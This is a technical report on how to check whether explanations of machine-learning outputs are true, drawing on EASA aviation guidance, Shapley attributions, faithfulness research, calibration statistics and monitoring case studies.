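# Validating Explanations of Machine-Learning Outputs by Monitoring and by Quantified Uncertainty

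## What an explanation of a model output claims, and what would make it valid

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer has fitted to past data. For each new case it returns an output, which may be a prediction, a classification, a recommendation or a text. A large model has so many fitted numbers that nobody can tell from reading them why it produced a particular output, and the field of explainable AI tries to supply the reasons. In this field, an explanation is information given with an output about why the model produced it or how far to rely on it. An explanation is valid if what it claims is true. A single explanation usually makes several claims, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

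### Four claims in one message

EUROCONTROL, the European organisation for the safety of air navigation, has developed a neural network that predicts how fast an aircraft will climb. Krastev (2021) says in *Use of AI in Climb and Descent Calculation* that the network is needed because nobody can correctly assess some quantities, such as the aircraft's take-off mass, a few hours before departure. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the network as a worked example, and its *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* lists the network's ten inputs. They include the aircraft's type, registration mark and operator, the coordinates of the two airports, the altitude band and the climb rate in the flight plan.

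In reality the prediction feeds a larger calculation of the flight's path. Suppose instead that it went straight to an air traffic controller, who reads this (the message and its numbers are invented): predicted climb rate 2,300 feet per minute; main reasons, aircraft type and planned climb rate; reliability, within 300 feet per minute on nine flights out of ten. The controller has just received four claims:

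- The output is right. This aircraft will climb at about 2,300 feet per minute.
- The stated reliability is right. Over many flights with such a message, nine in ten will come within 300 feet per minute of the prediction.
- The named inputs really drove the model. The network arrived at 2,300 because of the aircraft type and the planned rate.
- The named inputs matter in the physical world. Type and planned rate affect how fast aircraft climb.

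Any of these can be true while another is false. Suppose the aircraft is unusually heavy and climbs at only 1,700. The output was wrong, but the reasons may still accurately describe what the network computed, because take-off mass is not among its inputs. The reliability statement may also be true, because it allowed for one miss in ten. If instead the aircraft climbs at exactly 2,300, but only six in ten flights with the same message come within the stated margin, the output is right and the stated reliability is false.

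An explanation can also be false when the output is correct. For example, a registration mark identifies one airframe and so determines its type. A network could learn to recognise individual aircraft by their registrations and hardly use the type input. Its predictions might be just as good, and no controller would object to "aircraft type" as a reason, even though that input had almost no effect on the predictions.

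A claim about the physics can be true when the corresponding claim about the model is false, and vice versa. EASA reports that when the developers ranked some forty candidate inputs by their importance to the climb predictions, the latitude of the departure airport ranked above the aircraft type. Latitude does not make an aircraft climb, so presumably it stands in for things that vary with place, such as local departure procedures. An explanation that named latitude could be true of the network and still mislead a controller about aircraft. One that named take-off mass would be sound physics but false of the network, which never receives mass as an input. Vilone and Longo (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, note more generally that models fitted to data exploit associations that are not guaranteed to be causal.

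### Forms of explanation

The message above combines a short list of inputs with a reliability statement. Designers can choose other forms of explanation, each of which commits them to a different claim.

| Form | What the controller might read | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution: a number for each input's share in the output | Aircraft type +350, planned climb rate +150 | The numbers divide the model's output correctly, under a stated rule for leaving inputs out |
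| Counterfactual: a changed input that would have changed the output | With an average planned rate, the prediction would have been 2,200 | The model returns 2,200 when someone makes that change |
| Example-based | The five most similar past flights climbed at 2,150 to 2,450 | The records are correct and, if the examples count as reasons, those flights shaped the output |
| Written reasons | This type climbs well and the crew has planned a steep climb | Each statement matches something the model computed |
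| Reliability statement | Within 300 feet per minute on nine flights in ten | The frequency holds over many flights |

A counterfactual is the easiest of these to check against the model, because anyone with access can run the changed input. But users can easily read too much into it. Many different changes may lead to the same result, and the user typically sees only one. A controller may also take the counterfactual as a prediction about the aircraft (if a gentler climb is filed, the aircraft will climb more slowly) when it only describes the network.

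Written reasons carry the opposite risk, because an explanation can be fluent and persuasive and still miss the computations that influenced the output (*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, 2026). This report also counts a reliability statement as an explanation, even though it gives no reason for the output, because it helps readers judge how far to rely on that output.

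An explanation can also be local, covering one output, or global, covering the whole model. The ranking that put latitude above aircraft type is global. It averages over many flights, so it may be wrong about a particular flight. Which scope is useful depends on the reader. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) lists four parties in aviation who could need an explanation: the designer, the authorities, the pilot and the accident investigator. A designer looking for faults can use the global ranking, but a pilot deciding whether to act on one output needs the local explanation.

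### The Shapley value

The figures +350 and +150 in the table are Shapley values. The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among its players. For a model the players are the inputs, and Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, give the share of input *i* as

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{M!}\sum_{R}\left[\,v(S^R\cup\{i\}) - v(S^R)\,\right]$$

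Here *M* is the number of inputs, and *R* runs over all *M*! orders of adding them one at a time. *S*ᴿ is the set of inputs that come before input *i* in order *R*, and *v*(*S*) is the model's output when only the inputs in *S* are known. The formula gives the change in output from adding input *i*, averaged over all the orders.

This example considers only the two inputs in the controller's message, the aircraft type and the planned rate. The network predicts 1,800 for a reference flight. Substituting the real aircraft type alone raises the prediction to 2,200, substituting the real planned rate alone raises it to 2,000, and substituting both raises it to 2,300. The type therefore adds 400 if it is substituted first and 300 if it is substituted second, while the planned rate adds 200 if first and 100 if second. Each input's Shapley value is the average of its two contributions, which is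 350 for the type and 150 for the planned rate. These values sum to 500, the whole difference between the predictions for this flight and the reference flight.

Separately the two inputs would account for 600, and together they account for 500. The formula splits the overlap of 100 evenly between them. That is a convention about fairness, and no fact about the network makes it the right one. (With forty inputs there are about a trillion combinations to evaluate, so software usually estimates the values from a sample, which adds a sampling error.)

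A larger choice in defining *v*(*S*) is what values to give the "unknown" inputs, since a network with ten inputs always needs ten numbers. Chen and colleagues compare two methods. The interventional method uses values from other cases, whatever the known inputs are. The observational method uses values typical of cases that share the known inputs. Suppose the network uses the aircraft type and ignores the registration, and that the type alone moves the prediction from 1,800 to 2,300. The interventional method gives the type 500 and the registration nothing. The observational method gives each 250, even though the network ignores the registration, because knowing the registration amounts to knowing the type.

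Chen and colleagues showed the same thing on real data. They fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to health records of 25,535 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but leaving out body mass index. The interventional method gave body mass index no credit, while the observational method gave it some because it correlates with inputs the model uses. In a lending experiment, they moved applicants' features to the average one by one, in the order each method ranked them. The interventional order lowered the model's predicted risk of default much faster. In a simulation where 40 genes out of 1,000 determined the response to a drug, the observational ranking recovered more of the true 40. They do not conclude that either method is wrong, but that attributions can be true to the model or true to the data.

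The controller's message is presented as true to the model, which points to the interventional method. But that method runs the network on flights that cannot exist, such as a wide-body airliner carrying the registration of a turboprop, and the resulting numbers depend partly on how the network behaves on them. They also depend on the reference flight. If it were of the same aircraft type, the type would get an attribution of zero. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from a survey of such methods that none is free of assumptions, and that anyone who reports an attribution should report its assumptions too. They also warn against reading attributions as causal effects in the world, which requires further assumptions about how the data arose. An attribution that is "true to the data" is therefore not enough to support the physical claim.

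### Faithfulness

The claim about the model concerns faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what the model actually computed. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights words in a text as the reasons for its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users make better decisions with this system because the highlighted punctuation looks silly and makes them doubt the answer. The highlighting indicates whether an answer is reliable but has nothing to do with how the model reached it, so better decisions by users are not evidence of faithfulness. Expert approval is not evidence either. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a person who could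 judge whether the explanation matches the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

An explanation can only be faithful if it claims something definite, and the usual forms are vague about what they claim. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that a list of reasons can mean either that the output depends on those inputs or that those inputs are enough to produce it. These two readings can conflict. Suppose the network can identify the kind of aircraft equally well from the type or the registration. Changing the type alone then leaves the prediction at 2,300, so the prediction does not depend on it. But the type and planned rate are still enough to produce 2,300. The explanation "Main reasons: aircraft type and planned climb rate" is therefore partly false on the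 first reading and true on the second. An attribution is also ambiguous, since its numbers may predict how the output would change or may only be a ranking. Shanklin and colleagues prove that three common measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, and they think this is mostly because it is unclear what the explanation asserts.

Sometimes the setting narrows the choice. An American lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its principal reasons, and the official interpretation of the rule, which Shanklin and colleagues examine, requires these reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". This requirement concerns the model, so a notice can meet it even if the refusal was a mistake. The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Few other settings have requirements worded this specifically.

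Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will differ from what the model does on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg think it is unproductive to keep refuting methods with counterexamples, and would rather know the tasks and regions of the input space for which a method is faithful enough to use. For the climb-rate network, that might mean trusting the stated reasons for common jets and not showing them for rare types.

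### An early official statement

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposes that an explainable system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs ("explanation") and that its intended users should understand them ("meaningful"). A fluent but invented explanation would satisfy both principles, so the report adds "explanation accuracy", which requires the explanation to correctly reflect the reason for the output or the process behind it. This differs from decision accuracy, which is whether the output is correct. The report notes that decision accuracy had standard measures, while researchers were still developing measures for explanation accuracy. It also accepts that a short explanation may leave out much of the process and still be right for its audience.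 An air traffic controller monitoring many aircraft, for example, may need a short explanation.

Their fourth principle, "knowledge limits", is that a system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when its confidence in its output is high enough. A bird classifier would break this principle if it classified an apple, which lies outside its domain, or a bird in a photograph so blurred that confidence in the best answer falls below a threshold. For the climb-rate network, an aircraft type absent from its training data would similarly lie outside the domain. When EASA published the case, the network's behaviour on unknown aircraft types and airports had not yet been investigated.

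Explanation accuracy corresponds to the claim in the controller's message that the named inputs drove the model. Knowledge limits only partly cover the claim about reliability, because the threshold in the bird example is applied to the system's own confidence, and a system that is confident and wrong will pass it. Phillips and colleagues knew of only limited work on evaluating knowledge limits and did not review any. No principle specifically addresses the physical claim.

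### What the two kinds of evidence observe

European aviation guidance from the same year invites applicants to support the validity of an explanation with measurements from operation or by quantifying uncertainty. Monitoring in operation measures outcomes, such as the climb rate an aircraft achieved. After the flight, an analyst can use radar data to compare that rate with the 2,300 in the message, then repeat the comparison over thousands of flights and count how many came within 300 of the stated rate.

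Quantifying uncertainty means measuring spread. For the output, the spread is the range within which the true climb rate probably lies. For the explanation, it is how far the attribution moves when the developers refit the network on another sample of flights or choose another reference. A controller who reads "+350" probably assumes that a refit would not change it to +50, but nothing in the message supports that assumption.

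## The aviation requirement behind the two kinds of evidence

EASA asks for valid explanations in *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications*, a concept paper it published in December 2021. The paper sets out what EASA expected to ask of machine-learning systems, for which it had not yet written rules. Level 1 systems assist a person, who still makes the decisions. The paper's numbered objectives state what the applicant (the organisation seeking approval) should achieve. For some objectives, EASA adds an "anticipated means of compliance", which describes how applicants might show that they have met the objective.

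### Two objectives with the same evidence

EASA separates explanations by audience. Engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators need to understand the model, and they can study it at length. Pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers need "operational" explanations, which tell them how the system reached its results.

EASA set two objectives for operational explanations under the heading "Reliability of the information". It asked applicants in EXP-12 to ensure "the validity of the specified explanation" for each output relevant to the user's task. In EXP-13 it asked for systems that can indicate, as part of the explanation, how reliable their output is. Both objectives allow the same two kinds of evidence, "actual measurements (e.g. monitoring)" or "a quantification of the level of uncertainty".

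Only EXP-13 has a means of compliance. EASA wrote that because a system's decisions and diagnoses may not always be fully reliable, the system should compute a degree of reliability, and the explanation should include it when needed. EASA gave no such advice for EXP-12 and did not define validity alongside the objective, so an applicant has to guess whether EASA wants reasons that are true of the model, reasons that are true of aircraft, or just a sound reliability figure. The American lending rule is much more definite because it is explicitly about the factors that the lender used.

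### How accurate predictions can pass for valid explanations

Both kinds of evidence suit EXP-13, since both can show how far a predicted climb rate may be from the true one. Using the same evidence for EXP-12 is a problem.

The controller's message gives a rate of 2,300 feet per minute, within 300 on nine flights out of ten. Suppose the applicant compares 10,000 such predictions with radar data and finds 9,000 of them within 300. That is good evidence for the reliability statement, which is part of the explanation under EXP-13, so the applicant has also validated part of the explanation. It could in good faith enter the same figures under EXP-12 and do no further checks. But nobody has checked whether the aircraft type and the planned rate drove the predictions, and the count would still be 9,000 if the network instead recognised individual aircraft by their registrations.

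Quantified uncertainty has a further problem, because EASA does not specify in EXP-12 what the uncertainty applies to. In EXP-13, it clearly applies to the output. An applicant who assumes the same meaning in EXP-12 would support the stated reasons with a range for the climb rate, say 2,000 to 2,600, but the width of that range does not show whether the reasons are correct. The word "or" makes this worse because it lets the applicant rely on uncertainty alone. Some models compute their own uncertainty, so the evidence for an explanation might never have been compared with any flight.

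EXP-12 can also be read more generously. "E.g." makes monitoring only one example of a measurement, so the wording permits others that bear directly on the stated reason. For instance, a developer can change the aircraft type in the input, run the network again and record how far the prediction moves. Likewise, the uncertainty could be that of the explanation. On this reading EXP-12 is a reasonable objective, but applicants would already have to know which evidence they need, because the only example given is of a different kind. In the same paper, EASA describes monitoring as recording and processing data from daily operation to detect deviations from the system's expected behaviour, and a system can behave as expected while giving false reasons.

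Good performance may be a precondition for a useful explanation, but it is not evidence that the explanation is true. EASA wrote in the second issue of the concept paper, published in March 2024, that explainability is impractical without confidence in the model's performance. This is a sensible reason to keep the two objectives close together, because a controller has little use for the reasons behind a climb rate if the rate is usually wrong.

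It is also unclear whether "each output" in EXP-12 means every single prediction or every kind of prediction. The second is more likely, because another objective requires the applicant to assess whether each output needs an explanation, and an applicant can only do that in advance for kinds of output. However, evidence for a kind of output is an average and may not hold for rare aircraft types.

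### What the explanation is supposed to contain

Validity is the last of five attributes that EASA wants in an operational explanation (in 2021 it called this attribute "reliability"). The others concern how well the explanation serves its reader:

- **Understandability.** The explanation is clear and unambiguous.
- **Relevance.** The reader can use it to judge whether the decision or action is appropriate.
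- **Level of abstraction.** The amount of detail suits the task, the situation, the reader's expertise and the reader's trust in the system. A novice pilot may need more detail than an experienced one, and anyone short of time needs less.
- **Timeliness.** The explanation comes when the reader can use it, and the reader can ask for more. If a system can lower the undercarriage, for example, the crew should hear about it beforehand, because it changes how the aircraft performs.

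A false explanation can be clear, short and on time. It can also be relevant in EASA's sense, like the highlighted punctuation that helped Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary users spot wrong answers. Meeting the other four attributes therefore does not help an applicant show that an explanation is valid.

Under relevance, EASA also lists what an explanation might contain, and an applicant may have to validate many different things as a result. One item is how the system reasoned in the specific case, including "the weight given to each factor". This is a feature attribution, and its validity depends on what the model computed. Another is the source of the data behind a decision, so that both pilots in a cockpit work from the same weather information, for example. The applicant could verify the source from the system's logs. A third is the context and assumptions of the model's training, which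 the applicant can check against its own development records. Explanations may also describe the goal of an action, the circumstances the system took into account, and trade-offs, such as those between cost and operational needs.

Monitoring outcomes would not establish any of these. Only one of the contents EASA suggests for an explanation, the indication of reliability, clearly matches the two kinds of evidence in EXP-12, and it already has its own objective.

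How much of this applies to a product depends on what the product does. At Level 1A, where the system only improves the information a person works with, EASA sees no need for special explanations beyond existing rules on interface design. One of its examples is a tool that analyses climb profiles when a controller checks a climb for conflicts. At Level 1B, the system helps a person choose, for instance by proposing the best airport for a diversion, and the person needs an explanation to decide whether to follow it. A climb-rate message that only feeds into a conflict check might therefore not fall under the objective at all.

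### The change of 2024

On 24 February 2023, EASA (2023) released a draft of the second issue for comment. It extended the guidance to Level 2, where people and AI systems work as a team. The draft left EXP-12 and EXP-13 unchanged, including their numbers, heading and two kinds of evidence. EASA changed them in the final version of March 2024, when it also renumbered many objectives. A reference to "EXP-12" is therefore ambiguous without a date, because in the 2024 version EXP-12 is the objective on relevance.

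| | December 2021 | February 2023 draft | March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity of the explanation | EXP-12 | EXP-12 | EXP-17 |
| Evidence named for it | Measurements or quantified uncertainty | Measurements or quantified uncertainty | None |
| Means of compliance for it | None | None | None |
| Reliability of, or confidence in, the output | EXP-13 | EXP-13 | EXP-04 |
| Evidence named for it | Measurements or quantified uncertainty | Measurements or quantified uncertainty | Measurements or quantified uncertainty |
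| Recording of operational data | EXP-04 | EXP-04 | EXP-09 |

Under EXP-17, which is one sentence long, the applicant should ensure the validity of the specified explanation for each output relevant to the task. The wording about measurements and uncertainty now appears only in the new EXP-04, which concerns confidence in the output. EASA moved that objective from the part on explanations for users to the part on assurance of the AI system.

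EASA gives no reason alongside the new objective, but other edits suggest one. EASA changed the heading "Reliability of the information" to "Validity of the explanation" and renamed the attribute from reliability to validity. In the passage about pilots who use different data sources, the draft said that the reliability of the values may vary, whereas the final text refers to the level of confidence in them. A later heading about monitoring performance now refers to monitoring confidence in the output. Someone at EASA seems to have noticed that "reliability" covered two different properties and edited the text to separate them.

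If so, the edit stops applicants from citing EXP-17 to argue that accurate predictions are among the listed evidence for a valid explanation, but it leaves them with no list of evidence. The old wording at least directed people to collect some data, and a careful applicant could have read it as a request for the right data.

EASA may have had nothing better to offer. It calls explainability a key area of current research and expects new techniques to make further means of compliance possible. For now it mentions methods for producing explanations, mainly for models that process images. These include saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced the output, and local approximation, in which a simple model approximates the complex one around a single case. Applicants may use these methods for operational explanations too. However, the methods don't test whether the explanations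 they produce are true, and a saliency map can be as unfaithful as any other attribution.

EASA says more about what developers need. In the 2024 version, it wants explanations for developers to strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, help detect remaining bias in the model, and support the claim that there are no unintended behaviours. Only a faithful explanation can serve these purposes, though EASA does not use the word "faithfulness" in this passage. It states no comparable purpose for the controller's explanation, so what validity means for that explanation remains open.

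### Monitoring confidence and recording data

While EXP-17 is one sentence long, EASA gives applicants a whole chain of objectives about monitoring the system. The system should be able to indicate confidence in its output (EXP-04) and to monitor three things during operation:

- whether its inputs lie within the operational design domain, the stated conditions under which the model is meant to work (EXP-05);
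- whether its outputs stay within the specified performance limits (EXP-06);
- whether its confidence stays at the specified level (EXP-07).

EASA asks about the distribution of the inputs as well as their range. A check on the range alone would miss, for example, a day when every airport lies within the permitted coordinates but far more flights leave from a few mountain airports than in the training data.

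The results then have to reach people who can act on them. Under EXP-18, users' training and instructions should include procedures for when the monitoring reports a problem. Under EXP-19, users should receive information about unsafe operating conditions in time to take corrective action. If the climb-rate system reported a margin of 900 feet per minute instead of the usual 300, the controller's procedure might be to disregard the prediction and leave more room around the aircraft.

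These are useful protections against bad outputs, but none of them compares an explanation with the model, so a system could pass every check while its explanations identify the wrong inputs. EXP-07 also has the same weakness as the confidence threshold in the NIST report, because it relies on the system's own reported confidence.

EXP-09 matters more for validity because it concerns the records that any later check would need. EASA wants applicants to provide the means to record and retrieve data that will explain afterwards how the system behaved and how it interacted with its user. EASA gives three uses for the data. The operating organisation monitors whether people are using the system safely, the applicant looks for problems such as inputs drifting away from the conditions assumed at the start, and investigators reconstruct what happened in an accident.

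For routine monitoring, the records should let analysts detect deviations from expected behaviour and determine the nature, time and severity of each. Analysts should also be able to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs during a deviation and follow trends over longer periods. Under EXP-08, the records also include the results of monitoring inputs, outputs and confidence. In 2021 EASA also set minimum retention periods of 30 days for monitoring data and 60 days for data relevant to an investigation. It had dropped the 60-day minimum by the 2023 draft and the 30-day minimum by the final version.

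With the recorded inputs and a copy of the model, a developer can rerun the model on a flight months later and test whether the aircraft type affected the prediction. The developer also needs to know what the controller read, but EASA does not explicitly list the explanation among the data to record. The explanation may count as an output of the system or as part of the interaction with the user, so the objective arguably covers it. Either way, an applicant who intends to validate explanations should record them, together with the settings that produced them. Without the reference flight, for example, nobody can recompute a Shapley value of +350. The applicant should also record outcomes, such as the climb rate that the aircraft achieved. That rate is neither an input nor an output of the network, so someone has to obtain it from radar data and match it to the prediction.

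### Legal status and later drafts

These objectives are not binding law. In both issues, EASA writes that the paper "does not constitute at this stage definitive or detailed guidance" and warns that the information does not guarantee final approval. The papers still matter to applicants because EASA can refer to them in the documents of a particular certification project, and until formal rules exist, they are the best indication of what EASA will ask for.

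An applicant who cannot fully meet an explainability objective may also be able to cover the remaining risk with an extra layer of protection. EASA allowed this in the 2021 paper, where it accepted that some systems would fall short. The applicant might, for instance, monitor the model's outputs and switch to a conventional backup when they go wrong. This can protect an aircraft from a bad output, but it doesn't help a controller who has been given false reasons for a good output.

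On 10 November 2025 EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, its first regulatory proposal on AI in aviation. The notice proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act and its requirements for high-risk systems. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, the consultation was to last three months, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to build the general framework into the regulations of each aviation domain. A summary on the website 120magl lists operational explainability among the proposed specifications, under human-centred design.

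On 3 June 2026 EASA published a draft of the concept paper's third issue, and it accepted comments until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), symbolic AI, and Level 3 systems, whose users may be far away or absent. mefby's blog post on the draft's opening chapters, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), points out that the draft is no more binding than its predecessors. Level 3 will somewhat change the question of whether an explanation is valid. EASA had already noted in 2021 that a fully autonomous system has no end user who needs an explanation, which leaves engineers, authorities and investigators as the people who do.

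EASA's public summaries of the two drafts describe their scope and do not mention the validity of explanations. The status paper that EASA (2026) prepared for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities does not mention it either. The paper suggests questions an authority could ask an applicant, including how the applicant has dealt with alerts, explanations and training, and how it will detect data drift and falling performance after deployment. None of them is about whether the explanations are true. The paper lists the March 2024 issue as published and the third issue as still a proposal, so the single sentence of EXP-17 was then EASA's latest final wording on validity.

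## Checking explanations against recorded outcomes

With good operating records, an analyst can check an explanation months after a controller has read it. For the climb-rate message the check has five steps:

1. The system logs the inputs, the output, the explanation as the controller saw it, and the version of the model. The version matters because a retrained network is a different network, and its flights should not count for or against the old one.
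2. When the radar track arrives, a program attaches the achieved climb rate to the log entry.
3. The analyst turns the explanation into a claim that the climb rate could contradict.
4. Before looking at the results, the analyst decides how large a discrepancy will count as a failure.
5. The analyst runs the comparison.

It is easy to compare "within 300 feet per minute on nine flights out of ten" with recorded outcomes, but hard to do the same for "main reasons, aircraft type and planned climb rate". The difficulty of obtaining outcomes also varies a lot between fields. In *Monitoring and explainability of models in production*, Klaise, Van Looveren and colleagues (2020) contrast online advertising, where outcomes arrive automatically and almost at once, with medical imaging, where an expert has to supply each one and experts disagree. If a recorded outcome is wrong, a true explanation can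 look false.

### Reliability statements

A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, about 90% of the outputs it rates as 90% reliable should be correct.

Suppose a system rates 1,000 outputs as 90% reliable and 860 of them are right. If that rating were accurate, 900 would be right on average, with a standard error of √(1,000 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 9.5. The shortfall of 40 is about 4.2 standard errors, which chance alone would produce less than once in 10,000 trials. The rating is almost certainly wrong, and the true reliability is probably between 84% and 88%. With 86 right out of 100, the shortfall would be only 1.3 standard errors, too small to show that the rating is wrong.

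This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, but often they aren't. A strong wind, for example, may throw off every prediction on the same afternoon. If the 1,000 flights came from 50 days, with 20 flights a day, and the errors of any two flights on the same day had a correlation of 0.1, the standard error would rise from 9.5 to about 16. The same shortfall would then be 2.5 standard errors, which is still suspicious but much less conclusive.

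The threshold in step four depends on the smallest shortfall that matters. To have an 80% chance of catching a drop from 90% to 86%, at a 5% risk of a false alarm, the analyst needs about 390 independent cases. Catching a drop to 89% takes about 5,700. Repeated testing also adds false alarms. An analyst who runs a fresh test every month at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Quality engineers handle this with a CUSUM chart, which keeps a running total of the shortfall and raises an alarm when the total crosses a limit. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) adapts such charts to machine learning. In its simulations, the limit is set so that a model that had not deteriorated would have a 10% chance of a false alarm over the whole run of 4,000 cases.

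Many systems state a different probability for each case. The analyst then groups the outputs by stated probability and plots the observed frequency in each group against the stated one. This plot is a reliability diagram, and a calibrated system's points lie on its diagonal. Here is an invented example with 1,000 flights:

| Stated probability | Flights | Right | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
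| 70% | 200 | 160 | 80% | 10 points |
| 90% | 300 | 264 | 88% | 2 points |
| 95% | 500 | 450 | 90% | 5 points |

The average stated probability is 88.5% and 87.4% of the outputs are right, so the system looks fine overall. But it is too pessimistic about the doubtful flights and too optimistic about the others. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures this by averaging the gaps, with each group weighted by its size:

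$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|a_b - c_b\right|$$

Here *n* is the number of outputs, *n_b* the number in group *b*, *a_b* the fraction of those outputs that are correct, and *c_b* the group's average stated probability. The ECE in the example is 5.1 percentage points.

Medical papers often report a calibration intercept and slope instead. According to *Individualized Prediction of Recurrence Following Uterine-Preserving Pelvic Organ Prolapse Repair*, an intercept far from 0 means that the predictions are too high or too low overall, and a slope below 1 means that they are too extreme, as they are in the table. Several models in that study distinguished higher-risk from lower-risk patients well, but their intercepts were so far from 0 that their probabilities would need correcting before clinical use.

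The ECE can overstate how poorly calibrated a system is, because small groups show gaps by chance. If every group has 20 outputs and a stated probability of 90%, a perfectly calibrated system will still have an ECE of about 5 points on average. A low ECE also does not guarantee that the probabilities are useful. A system that gives 90% for every flight can have an ECE of zero without helping the controller tell a doubtful prediction from a safe one.

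The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). It rewards a system for telling cases apart, so it is a poor test of calibration on its own. *Electrocardiogram-Based Mental Stress Detection Amid Everyday Activities Using Machine Learning* counts a model as well calibrated if its Brier score is below 0.20. The 1,000 outputs that missed their announced reliability by 4.2 standard errors have a Brier score of 0.12, so they would easily meet that standard.

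### What an outcome can say about a reason

The attribution "Aircraft type +350" is compatible with any actual climb rate, because it describes how the network computed its prediction. To test it against radar data, the analyst has to add a claim that links the attribution to the flight.

One candidate is the physical claim that an aircraft of the reference type would have climbed 350 feet per minute more slowly. The analyst could compare past flights of the two types, but they probably also differ in route, operator and load. *FADO* (2026) separates an input's usefulness for prediction from the effect of changing it, and explains how they can differ. An input can vary with the outcome because both have a common cause, or because the outcome causes the input. In the paper, a standard Shapley workflow applied to data from a randomised marketing experiment highlighted an input that leaked the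 outcome. Such an input will agree very well with the recorded outcomes because it contains information about them, so a close match between attributions and outcomes can be a sign of a problem.

A more modest claim is that the input helped the model predict. Outcomes can contradict this claim, and Shapley values are a way to test it.

### Attributing the model's error

The Shapley formula divides up any quantity that depends on which inputs are known. Usually this quantity is the model's output. If the analyst uses the model's error instead, each input's Shapley value is its share in making the prediction worse or better.

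In the earlier example, the network predicted 1,800 for the reference flight, 2,200 with the real aircraft type alone, 2,000 with the real planned rate alone, and 2,300 with both. Suppose the aircraft actually climbed at 2,000. The four errors are then 200, 200, 0 and 300. Adding the type leaves the error unchanged if it comes first and raises it by 300 if it comes second, an average increase of 150, whereas it raises the prediction by an average of 350. Adding the planned rate lowers the error by 200 if it comes first and raises it by 100 if it comes second, an average decrease of 50. The two average changes in error, +150 and −50, sum to 100, which is the difference between the error of the full prediction and that of the reference.

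One flight shows very little, because even a useful input will sometimes increase the model's error. But the values can be averaged over thousands of flights, and as *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) points out, the average is a Shapley value for the model's expected error. An input with a negative average reduces that error. If the average rises above zero, something about that input has changed.

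In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) built a model to predict how long each patient would spend in the operating room. Their data covered 147,000 procedures at two large hospitals over four years, with 2,185 inputs. They trained the model on the first year, ran it on the other three as if it were in use, and plotted each input's share of the error over time.

The labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 were deliberately swapped two-thirds of the way through the data. The swap had no visible effect on the model's overall error, because the two rooms handled only a small fraction of the procedures. In the plot for room 6, however, the input's contribution to the error visibly switched from negative to positive.

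The other two problems were real, and nobody had noticed them. The input for general anaesthesia had a short spike in error, which the team traced to a broken link in one hospital's records system that left an automatically filled field blank. The third problem developed gradually. An input marking ablation for atrial fibrillation (a procedure for a heart rhythm disorder) improved the model's predictions at first but made them worse by the end. The hospital had started using new catheters and specialised technicians, and the procedure had become much shorter.

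This was a replay of old data, with one planted fault and two discoveries. A model with 2,185 inputs has 2,185 such plots, and at the 5% level about 109 of them would raise an alarm by chance. The ablation trend was far too strong to be explained by chance (p = 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁹), but a weaker trend could easily be noise.

The method tests whether an input still helps the model's predictions, but it doesn't directly test the explanation a user reads. After the swap, a scheduler might have read that a procedure would run long because it was in room 6. That explanation would have been faithful to the model, which received "room 6" as its input, even though the patient was in room 13. Outcomes also cannot reveal false reasons behind correct outputs, because finding those requires tests on the model itself. The method also needs recorded outcomes, though *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand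 the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (Decker, Thon and colleagues, 2024) attributes an estimated change in performance to feature shifts without them.

### Diagnoses checked in live operation

The clearest recent comparisons of explanations with outcomes come from large computer networks. When an online service fails, a diagnostic system names the probable cause, and engineers later work out the actual cause. The system's output is itself the explanation, so the engineers' finding can directly contradict it.

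In *KRCA*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe such a system at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company whose platform runs on more than 200,000 small services that call one another. KRCA narrows the search to a few suspicious services, arranges their abnormal measurements in a graph of possible causes, and has language models check the graph and write a report. From October 2025 to March 2026, the company collected 483 emergency incidents. For each one, the engineers responsible for the affected services established which service had failed and how. KRCA identified both correctly in 82% of the incidents.

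KRCA failed for two main reasons. Some services lacked the measurements it needed, so its search stopped too early. In other incidents, several services failed at once, and KRCA could not separate the cause from the side effects.

With 483 incidents, the sampling error on the 82% accuracy is small (roughly 79% to 85%). However, KRCA sends its reports to the responsible engineers, who may have seen its answer before deciding on the correct one. If so, the 82% is probably somewhat too high. The scored incidents were also all emergencies, and they were a small part of KRCA's work. It handles more than 2,000 alerts a day, so if that rate held throughout, about one incident was scored for every 750 alerts. Its accuracy on routine alerts could be higher or lower.

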